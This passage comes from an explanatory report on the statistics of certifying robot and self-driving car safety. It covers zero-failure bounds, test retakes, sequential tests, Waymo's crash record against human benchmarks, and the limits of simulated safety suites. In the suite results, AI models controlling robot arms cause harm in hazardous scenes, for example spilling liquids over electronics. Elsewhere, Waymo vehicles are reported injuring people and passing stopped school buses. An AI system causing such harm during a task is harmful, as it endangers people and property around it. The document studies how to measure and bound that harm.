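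Bai and colleagues conclude that a better exam would put an upper confidence bound on the abort rate, or use a sequential test that stops early when the answer is clear. Either would require more episodes, but simulated episodes take little time. At a median of 70 seconds per episode, one simulator would take about six hours to run the 299 abort-free episodes needed to support a rate below 1%, and 58 hours to run the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The study used four simulators at once on a single graphics card.

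A longer exam would have made the agents' task harder, though. In three further campaigns, the researchers gave the agent about three times as many practice layouts for stacking three bowls, so that it would see more of the aborts. The agent reduced them, in one campaign from 36 to 4 per 128 layouts, but each of the three skills still aborted three to eight times in its exam.

### Testing until something passes

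The test allowed no retakes. If it had, the 5% error rate would have applied only to the first attempt. A robot whose harm rate is exactly at the claimed limit has a 5% chance of passing each time it is tested. Over five attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Over ten it is 40%, and it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

Changing the robot between attempts doesn't solve this, because a reader who sees only the final certificate can't tell whether the changes made the robot safer. If none of them did, five versions have the same 23% chance of producing a pass as five attempts by one version.

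Restarting the count after every harm is a less obvious way of retaking the test. Suppose a household robot hurts someone in 1 of every 100 tasks on average, and its maker waits for a run of 299 clean tasks before announcing that the rate is below 1 in 100. Getting that run will take about 1,900 tasks on average, or roughly three months at 20 tasks a day. The last 299 tasks will have been clean, but the robot will have hurt about 19 people by then.

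Reporting only the successful candidates has a similar effect. The exam rejected every skill that had an abort, so the seven that passed had none in their combined 700 episodes. Applying the rule of three to those episodes would put the seven skills' average abort rate below 0.43%. The twelve skills that met the success target had 11 aborts in 1,200 episodes, or 0.9%. Readers can make this comparison because Bai and colleagues report every campaign, including the failures.

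The ban on retakes also applied to each campaign separately, but most tasks had several campaigns. If all three skills for stacking two bowls had a 3% abort rate, there was a 14% chance that at least one would finish its exam without an abort.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds on a robot's failure probability and lets the user set the chance of accepting an unsafe robot. These bounds need a correction if the user tests several control programs and keeps the best, as the paper shows with a simulated robot hand handling an egg.

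The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the attempts. A maker who wants up to five attempts and a total error of 5% can allow 1% for each by testing at 99% confidence. To bound the harm rate at 1 in 100, each attempt then needs 459 failure-free trials instead of 299.

If the maker doesn't know how many attempts there will be, each attempt can get half the previous one's share of the error budget, starting at 2.5%, so the total never exceeds 5%. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the first attempt needs 3,688 clean trials, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. Each new attempt needs about 690 more trials than the last, which seems a modest increase for being allowed to try again. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) similarly divides an error budget among repeated tests so that one guarantee covers all of them.

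### Fixed lengths and sequential tests

A tester who fixes the length and the number of allowed harms beforehand, and runs the test once, gets the error rate in the tables. The error rate can rise when the results influence the length. For example, a tester plans a 3-million-hour test that allows no harms, sees one, and then switches to the 4.74-million-hour plan that allows one. Each plan has a 5% error rate on its own, but a robot at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its total chance of passing is 7.6%. If the tester would also switch to the plan that allows two harms, the chance is 9.4%.

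*AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot control programs, warns in general terms that letting evaluators stop testing whenever they like produces more false positives unless they correct for it, and that many common forms of p-hacking (fishing for a significant result) work this way.

A tester may look at the results early and quote 3/*n* at any point only if they count from the first trial and stop no later than the first harm. The bound is then too low only when the robot has completed more than about 3/*p* trials without harm, where *p* is its true rate. The chance of this is at most about 5%, however the tester decides when to stop.

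A sequential test lets the tester watch the results as they come in and still count harms. Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. For the household robot, it could compare the limit of one injury per million hours with the rate the maker believes, one per 10 million. The tester keeps a running ratio of the record's probability at the safer rate to its probability at the limit. The ratio starts at 1. Every injury-free million hours multiplies it by about 2.5, and every injury divides it by 10.

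The robot passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to one-fifth. Over many tests of a robot at the limit, the ratio averages 1. If more than 5% of those tests reached 20, the average would exceed 1, so such a robot passes at most 5% of the time. By the same argument, a robot with the safer rate fails at most 20% of the time.

With no injuries, the robot passes after 3.33 million hours, about 330,000 more than in the fixed test. An injury in the first 770,000 hours fails it at once. If the first injury comes later, the robot can still pass at 5.89 million hours. A second injury before 3.33 million hours fails it, and a later one moves the passing point to 8.45 million hours. The longer test therefore allows a robot to pass after one injury, which the fixed test does not.

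Two recent papers build more general tests of this kind for robots and control systems. *Anytime-Valid Certification* uses e-values, which are running scores that, like the ratio above, are unlikely ever to get large if the system is unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) checks a candidate program each time a new batch of runs arrives, and stops when the upper bound on the program's cost is low enough or the data budget runs out. This method caps the chance of wrongly promoting each candidate, so a developer with many candidates still needs to choose caps that add up to an acceptable total.

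Someone judging another party's test usually can't verify when the plan was made. The best evidence is a dated public plan. Without one, a round number such as 3 million hours is slightly more reassuring than 3,127,400, which suggests that someone decided when to stop while the test was running.

### How far a clean result should move belief

When a robot passes a test that bad robots rarely pass, a buyer also needs to know how often good robots pass to decide how much more to trust it. The likelihood ratio compares the two by dividing the probability of the result if the robot has the worse of two harm rates by its probability if the robot has the better one. Multiplying the odds before the test that the robot has the worse rate by this ratio gives the odds after it.

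For *n* clean trials, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂)]^*n*, where *p*₁ is the worse rate and *p*₂ the better one. Kaur gives the example of 520 clean trials and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The ratio is then 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. A buyer who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%.

A single harm in the 520 trials would have a ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability of the worse rate to 61%. At these rates, one harm is stronger evidence than a clean record. At higher rates, the clean record is stronger evidence. If the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean trials cut the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 7%. Even one harm in 520 trials then favours the better rate, because a robot with the worse rate would have caused about five. A test that allows no harms would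 still fail a robot that caused one.

Kaur also calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds of the worse of two harm rates by a given factor. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it takes 1,386 clean trials to halve the odds, 4,602 to divide them by ten and 9,204 to divide them by 100. If both rates are a thousand times lower, the numbers are about a thousand times higher. Fewer trials are needed when the rates are further apart. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, it takes 770 clean trials to halve the odds.

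If the worse rate is exactly the claimed limit, a pass at 95% confidence can cut the odds of that rate by a factor of about 20 at most, because a robot at the limit passes 5% of the time and a perfect robot always passes. The factor can be larger if the worse rate is above the limit. A robot at twice the limit passes a zero-harm test only about 0.25% of the time, so the factor can reach about 400. In the earlier example of 1,000 robot designs, the 990 bad ones were exactly at the limit, so passing the test could only reduce the odds against a good design from 99:1 to about 5:1.

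The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe system as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should approve a system only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Suppose a household robot causes harm either once in 100 tasks (unsafe) or once in 100,000 (safe). If the regulator starts from even odds, 459 harm-free tasks are enough. If the regulator starts from 99-to-1 odds that the robot is unsafe, as with the 1,000 designs, 917 are needed.

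## The mileage argument from self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. For deaths, they would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles if they were perfect, and billions if they were only somewhat better than people. The report concluded that no company could drive that far before selling its cars. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, enough to check much of the argument against a real record.

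### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles as their benchmarks. They converted miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

They first calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is below the benchmark, using the zero-failure formula with each mile as a trial. For deaths, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles, which would take the 100 cars 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the requirement is 64 million miles, and at 99% it is 422 million.

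Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, as the rule of three implies. Even a fleet five times as safe would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death.

The second question was how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to a given precision. If *λ* is the assumed rate and *δ* the permitted relative error, the number of miles *n* at 95% confidence is

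*n* = (1.96/*δ*)² / *λ*.

The numerator is the number of failures the tester has to observe, which is 96 for an error of 20%. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Halving the error would require four times as many miles. A regulator who only wants to know whether the cars are safer than people doesn't need this precision, so the 8.8 billion miles matter less than the other two results.

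Finally, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are significantly safer than people, given that they really are. Here *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ the cars' true rate:

*n* = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the cars an 80% chance of passing. Cars that cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to show it. If the reduction is only 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

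| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate significantly below the human one, if 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

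The other two columns are just as important as the column on deaths, which is the one people usually quote. A perfect fleet could show within months that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. But real fleets aren't perfect. Google's cars had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, in their first 1.3 million miles.

The billions of miles in the bottom row depend heavily on assuming that the cars are only 20% safer than people. If they were five times as safe, a test that allowed two deaths would need 578 million miles, and the cars would have an 87% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock also mention testing the weaker claim that the cars are not much worse than people. If the cars are really 20% safer, showing that they are at most 20% more dangerous would take about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the 11 billion, because the gap between the two rates is twice as wide.

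Kalra and Paddock concluded in their RAND report that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", and they recommended adding other evidence, such as accelerated tests, simulation and pilot schemes. A later Bayesian reply lowered the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million by counting evidence from before the test.

### The death rate has changed, and so should the unit

The safer human drivers are, the further a self-driving car has to drive to show that it matches them. At the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-death test would have needed 173 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated the 2024 rate at about 1.2, which lowers RAND's figure from 275 million miles to about 250 million.

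A bigger correction comes from what is counted. RAND's rate counts people killed on all roads, including freeways, whereas a company's record counts its own cars that were in a fatal crash. Waymo explains the problem with two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A self-driving car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as a human driver if its rate were compared with the first figure. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so in practice this mistake would make the car look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it should.

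In the cities where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's rate. At the higher rate, the zero-death test requires 136 million miles.

### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so RAND's 275 million miles would now take about 16 months instead of 12.5 years. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's claim, which was about testing before release, because Waymo drove nearly all of its miles while running a taxi service.

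The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are 95% Poisson intervals on those counts, assuming the benchmark is exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
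| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Injuries were also reduced for people outside the car, with 7 pedestrian crashes against about 93 expected and 9 cyclist crashes against 65 expected. Rear-end crashes, whether the Waymo hit another vehicle or was hit, fell least, by 48%.

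Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo's June announcement reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same 5.4 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance 30% of the time. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but human drivers would have had about ten, so the Los Angeles result is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there.

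All of these figures include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. A moving Waymo hit someone in a way that might have been its fault in only one, which injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes were stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

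Leaving out the crashes that other drivers caused would make Waymo look much better, but the comparison would be unfair unless the human benchmark left them out too, because human drivers also get hit from behind at red lights.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Crash rates for human drivers and self-driving cars are hard to compare, mainly because people and companies don't report the same crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until 2025 they had to report even contact that did almost no damage. Human drivers often don't call the police even when someone is hurt. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

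Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since its own freeway mileage is still small. It then weights each part of the county by how much Waymo drives there, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to account for the 32% that go unreported. It doesn't do this for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, although some of those presumably go unreported too.

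Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate is still 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82%.

The choice of streets and units matters more. RAND's national figure for human drivers is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, and Waymo's own rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. These rates aren't directly comparable, so the 13% gap between them is not a reliable measure of how much safer Waymo is. RAND's figure counts injured people, includes freeway miles and leaves out unreported injuries, while Waymo's covers city streets and counts each of its cars in any crash where someone claimed to be hurt. A buyer comparing a robot with humans should ask for the human rate in the same places, counted in the same way.

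Kalra and Paddock also worried that the human rate is itself an estimate. Waymo partly addressed this by recalculating one comparison with benchmarks based on different amounts of human driving. Above 100 million human miles, the confidence interval barely changed. Human drivers in these cities cover billions of miles, so almost all of the random error comes from Waymo's smaller number of crashes. But more human miles don't fix systematic errors, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

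### The IIHS analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, dealt with the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the self-driving total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They dropped those that weren't on a public road, weren't really crashes or happened while a human was driving, which left 736. They then read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

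Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%), based on 14 Waymo crashes. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

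Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on very few miles.

Two reasonable benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely. Waymo's is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.3. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and its weighting towards dense streets probably explains much of the rest. The resulting estimates of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes are closer, because Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes. Waymo finds a 90% reduction, and Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76%. Two methods with different weaknesses both show a large reduction, which is better evidence than either figure alone.

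The IIHS analysis is only partly independent. Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements about the crashes, but the crash descriptions and mileage came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA or face penalties, but they don't have to report mileage.

A third comparison uses insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

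### Deaths

Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025, a car travelling at high speed hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it, according to Waymo's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

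None of these deaths seems to have been the Waymo's fault. They still have to count, because the human benchmark includes every moving or waiting car in a fatal crash, whoever caused it.

The first two fall within the 271 million miles. At 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. With RAND's rate of 1.09, the expected number is three, and two or fewer would happen 43% of the time. The first benchmark is the better match, but the result depends too much on the choice of benchmark to support a secure claim about deaths yet.

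Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only as part of the category of serious injury or worse. It also cites simulations in which its software avoided most of a set of real fatal crashes.

The 95% drop in serious-injury crashes does not show that deaths fell by about as much. Roughly one in ten serious-injury crashes among human drivers is fatal, but presumably two of Waymo's three were, the ones in San Francisco and Tempe. With only three crashes, this could be luck. Another plausible explanation is that a cautious car can avoid most of the serious crashes it would cause itself, but can do little about a driver who hits it at high speed while it waits at a light.

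Waymo may be close to a statistically significant result. A record with three fatal crashes would meet the 5% standard after 352 million miles, which Waymo would reach around mid-November 2026 at 4 million miles a week. This assumes no more fatal crashes by then, and the test would also need a count of the miles driven in Dallas, which the 271 million don't include. To keep the error rate at 5%, someone, preferably outside Waymo, would also have to set the mileage and the permitted number of fatal crashes in advance.

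### Mapped roads, average drivers and changing software

Critics have raised three main objections to Waymo's figures. According to Quartz's summary of *Los Angeles Times* reporting, analysts point out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that its benchmark comes from the same areas and types of road. That makes the comparison fair, but the claim doesn't extend to other operating conditions. None of the cities gets much snow, and the results exclude freeways.

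An incident in October 2025 shows what can happen at the edge of those conditions. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's published comparison leaves out crashes like this one because nothing hit the Waymo. The omission is fair, since police records also leave out human drivers in the same position, but it excludes a kind of harm that may be more common with robots than with people.

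The second objection is to the benchmark, the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Many of the human-driven cars are also old, so the insurance study compared Waymo with recent models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody can calculate their crash rate because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

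A related complaint is that Waymos often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymos in their crash sample. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This seems to answer the complaint about driving skill. Empty miles also add traffic, but at an 82% lower injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries increased.

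The objection about software is harder to answer, because Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times over the 271 million miles and the average describes no single version. Waymo argues that pooling versions is normal in road-safety research and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Its earlier results give this some support. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than expected. Subtracting those results from the June 2026 figures leaves about 100 million newer miles, and the reduction over those is also about 82%, so there is no sign that the recent software is worse.

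The newest version might still be worse, and no one could tell from deaths. A version would have to run unchanged for 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 34 weeks at the current pace, to show that its fatal-crash rate is below the human rate. Injury crashes allow a much faster check. In a week of the fleet's driving, human drivers would have about 15 at Waymo's benchmark rate, and Waymo has about three, so a return to the human rate would show up within a week or two.

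A fleet can also have a low crash rate despite a known hazard. In 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo's recall filing mentions no collisions, so none of these incidents appears in its crash rates, though a car could have hit a child stepping out from behind one of the buses.

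### What carries over to other robots

Kalra and Paddock's formulas work for any robot, with hours or tasks in place of miles. But the kind of data that lets outsiders check Waymo's claims is much harder to find for other robots.

Distance is a natural unit for measuring driving risk because a car's danger to others grows roughly with how far it drives, and governments already estimate how far people drive. A household robot's danger, however, depends far more on whether it is frying food or folding towels than on how long it works.

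Driving also has mandatory crash reports. When a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed its formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). No equivalent order requires manufacturers of household robots to report every scald or bruise. Employers have to record injuries to their workers, including some from accidents with warehouse and factory robots, but those records don't show how many hours the robots ran.

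To calculate a harm rate, outsiders need to know both the number of harms and the amount of exposure, and even in driving they rarely get both. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only US company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the others. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but China publishes no crash data, so its crash rate can't be calculated either. Makers of household robots will probably also have exposure data without harm data, because a robot can log its working hours but may not detect that it has hurt someone.

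*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly works around missing exposure data by comparing the mix of crash types for self-driving cars and human drivers. This comparison requires no mileage, so it covers every company that files reports. The same approach could show that burns make up an unusually large share of a household robot's injuries, but not whether burns are rare.

Third, driving has a human baseline that includes harm to other people. Workplace injury statistics leave out such harm, so a household robot's manufacturer can test the robot against a fixed limit but can't tell from that test whether it is safer than the person it replaces.

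Finally, cars injure people often enough for the injuries to be easy to count. At RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 94 injury crashes per million hours, and Waymo's own rate is about 17. The household robot's claim of less than one injury per million hours is far stricter than either, even though it ignores injuries that need only first aid. Waymo's 271 million miles would take about 11 million hours at that speed. A household fleet with that many hours and no injuries would have more than three times the hours needed to support the claim, but very few companies could log that many before selling a robot.

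## How far simulated safety suites reach

In simulation, a tester can run thousands of copies of a robot at once without hurting anyone, even before the maker has built the first real one. Researchers have published many suites of dangerous situations for robots controlled by AI models, but the larger ones have around a thousand tasks. Supporting the claim about the household robot would take about 36 million tasks without an injury.

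### The size of current suites

A safety suite is a fixed list of scenarios with a rule for deciding whether the robot caused harm. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LBJ-Bench, which has 91 hazardous scenes in which a robot arm at a table gets an instruction such as "close the microwave" while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of these tasks can be done safely, so the robot should not do them. Twelve similar scenes without a hazard test whether the robot can do such tasks at all. RoboRisk, the suite in the *LEASH* paper, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. Some of its tasks can be done safely, such as by carrying a cup of water around a laptop instead of over it.

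*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), gives the sizes of two larger suites. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in ten hazard categories, and AGENTSAFE has 1,350 hazardous tasks. A fifth suite, IS-Bench, has 161 household scenarios in which risks arise while the robot works.

The table gives the upper bound on the harm rate that a perfect score would support if each scenario were drawn independently from the situations a robot meets in use. The last column compares that bound with the example claim of one injury per million hours, or one per 12 million tasks.

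| Suite | Scenarios | Best bound at 95% | Multiple of the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTSAFE | 1,350 | 0.2% | 27,000 |
| SafeAgentBench | 750 | 0.4% | 48,000 |
| IS-Bench | 161 | 1.8% | 220,000 |
| RoboRisk, simulated | 92 | 3.2% | 380,000 |
| LBJ-Bench | 91 | 3.2% | 390,000 |
| RoboRisk, physical | 13 | 21% | 2.5 million |

A robot with a perfect score on AGENTSAFE could still cause harm once in about 450 tasks, or once every 38 hours at 12 tasks an hour. These suites also use scenarios chosen for their hazards, so the bounds apply only to the suites. Estimating the harm rate in daily use would require knowing how often each hazard comes up there.

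The tasks are also less varied than their number would imply. According to Li and colleagues, AGENTSAFE's 1,350 tasks come from only 45 scenarios, and 45 independent draws without a failure would give a bound of 6.4%. RoboRisk's 92 simulated tasks belong to 19 families that each share a layout and a hazard. In one family, for example, the robot has to put a phone into a bowl of water, a digital camera into coffee, or a television remote into soup. A robot that refuses to put a phone in water would probably refuse to do the same with a camera.

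RoboRisk's results suggest that harm rates vary greatly between families. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling the simulated arm without extra safeguards, caused harm in 31 of 276 runs. Two families, carrying liquids past things that must stay dry and putting down hot tools, account for 17 of those harms in just 27 runs. The other 17 families account for 14 harms in 249 runs. Without those two families, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate would have been 5.6% instead of 11.2%.

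A low harm rate on a suite may also mean that the robot can't do the tasks. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, caused harm in 1.1% of LBJ-Bench's hazardous episodes but completed none of the 12 safe scenes. After Chang and colleagues trained it further on harmless demonstrations, it completed 17% of the safe scenes and caused harm in 11% of the hazardous episodes. On a 13-task version of RoboRisk, a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API caused no harm in 39 runs. All 11 of its safe successes came from refusing a dangerous request or stopping when something unexpected happened.

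Among the models that completed at least half of LBJ-Bench's safe scenes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest harm rate, at 24%. When harm is this common, a few dozen scenarios are enough to show that a robot is unsafe, and a zero-failure bound isn't needed. Small suites become a weak test only when a robot no longer fails any of their scenarios.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

A tester can get more trials by running each scenario many times. Running RoboRisk's 92 simulated tasks 30 times each would give 2,760 trials. If all of them were independent and no harm occurred, the harm rate would be bounded below 0.11%. If every repeat of a task had to give the same result as the first run, the repeats would add no evidence, and the bound from the 92 distinct trials would be 3.2%.

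Runs of the same scenario usually have a correlation, *ρ*, somewhere between 0 (independent) and 1 (always the same outcome). The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would provide the same evidence. Survey statisticians usually calculate it by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario. With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 2,760 runs count as 178 independent trials and give a bound of 1.7%.

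That formula describes how correlation increases the error in an average. It isn't designed for the probability of seeing no harm at all. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly by giving each scenario its own harm probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Suppose the average probability is *p* and the correlation is again 0.5. The chance of harm in the first run of a scenario is then *p*. After one clean run it falls to *p*/2, after two to *p*/3, and so on. The second run therefore counts as about half a trial and the thirtieth as a thirtieth of one. The 30 runs together count as

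1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30 ≈ 4.0 trials,

so 92 scenarios give about 368 effective trials and a bound of 0.8%.

| Assumption about repeats | Effective trials | Bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,760 | 0.11% |
| Correlation 0.5, beta-binomial | 368 | 0.8% |
| Correlation 0.5, design effect | 178 | 1.7% |
| Identical | 92 | 3.2% |

The two middle rows differ by a factor of two although they use the same correlation. The design-effect figure is close to what a tester would get if a few scenarios caused harm about half the time and the rest never did. After 92 scenarios without harm, up to 3.2% of situations could still be of the dangerous kind, for a harm rate of up to about 1.6%. The beta-binomial model spreads the same average harm rate over more scenarios, many of which cause harm only occasionally. The tester is more likely to come across at least one of them, so a record without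 harm is stronger evidence that the harm rate is low.

A tester can't tell from a clean record which model is right or what the correlation is. If all 2,760 runs end without harm, the runs of each scenario agree perfectly, as they also would if they were independent and harm was very rare. To estimate the correlation, a tester needs some failures, perhaps from an earlier version of the robot or from a milder event such as a dropped cup, though the correlation for dropped cups may differ from the one for injuries. The cautious option is to count only the first run of each scenario, which gives a bound of 3.2% whatever the correlation is.

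New scenarios add far more effective trials per run than repeats do. In the beta-binomial example, running every scenario another 30 times would take 2,760 more runs and add about 63 effective trials. Running 63 new scenarios once each would add as many.

Rewording the instructions may not add much variety either. LBJ-Bench has three rewrites of each instruction, which hide the names of dangerous objects, give an everyday reason for the request, or do both. The average harm rate of the 12 language-model agents tested was 37.5% with the original wording and between 34.9% and 40.5% with the rewrites. When the three most cautious large models had refused the original instruction, they still refused at least 92% of the time after the dangerous object's name was hidden. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so only 17% of the time. The rewrites are therefore close to repeats for the strong models,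 which are the most likely to record no harm, but they are a real test for some of the weaker ones.

Trials in scenes that resemble the robot's training are even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues report that LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks, has almost the same configurations for training and testing, so a score above 90% may mostly reflect memorization. A tester who repeats familiar scenes with small changes could collect thousands of failure-free runs and learn little about how the robot would behave in a kitchen it has never seen.

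### Situations missing from the suite

More runs can't reveal anything about a situation that the suite leaves out. If a share *u* of the robot's use consists of untested situations, its overall harm rate is

(1 − *u*) × (rate in tested situations) + *u* × (rate in untested situations).

Suppose *u* is 0.1%. At 20 tasks a day, the household robot would meet an untested situation about every 50 days. Clean runs can push the first term towards zero, but they don't affect the second. Without some assumption about the untested situations, the tester has to allow for harm in all of them, so no number of clean runs can bound the overall rate below 1 in 1,000.

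Assuming that every untested situation ends in harm is very pessimistic. If the tester can justify assuming that at most one in 100 does, the floor falls to 1 in 100,000. That is still too high for the example claim of one injury per 12 million tasks. Under the same assumption, that claim would require untested situations to make up less than 1 in 120,000 tasks, so the suite couldn't leave out even a situation that a household meets once in 16 years.

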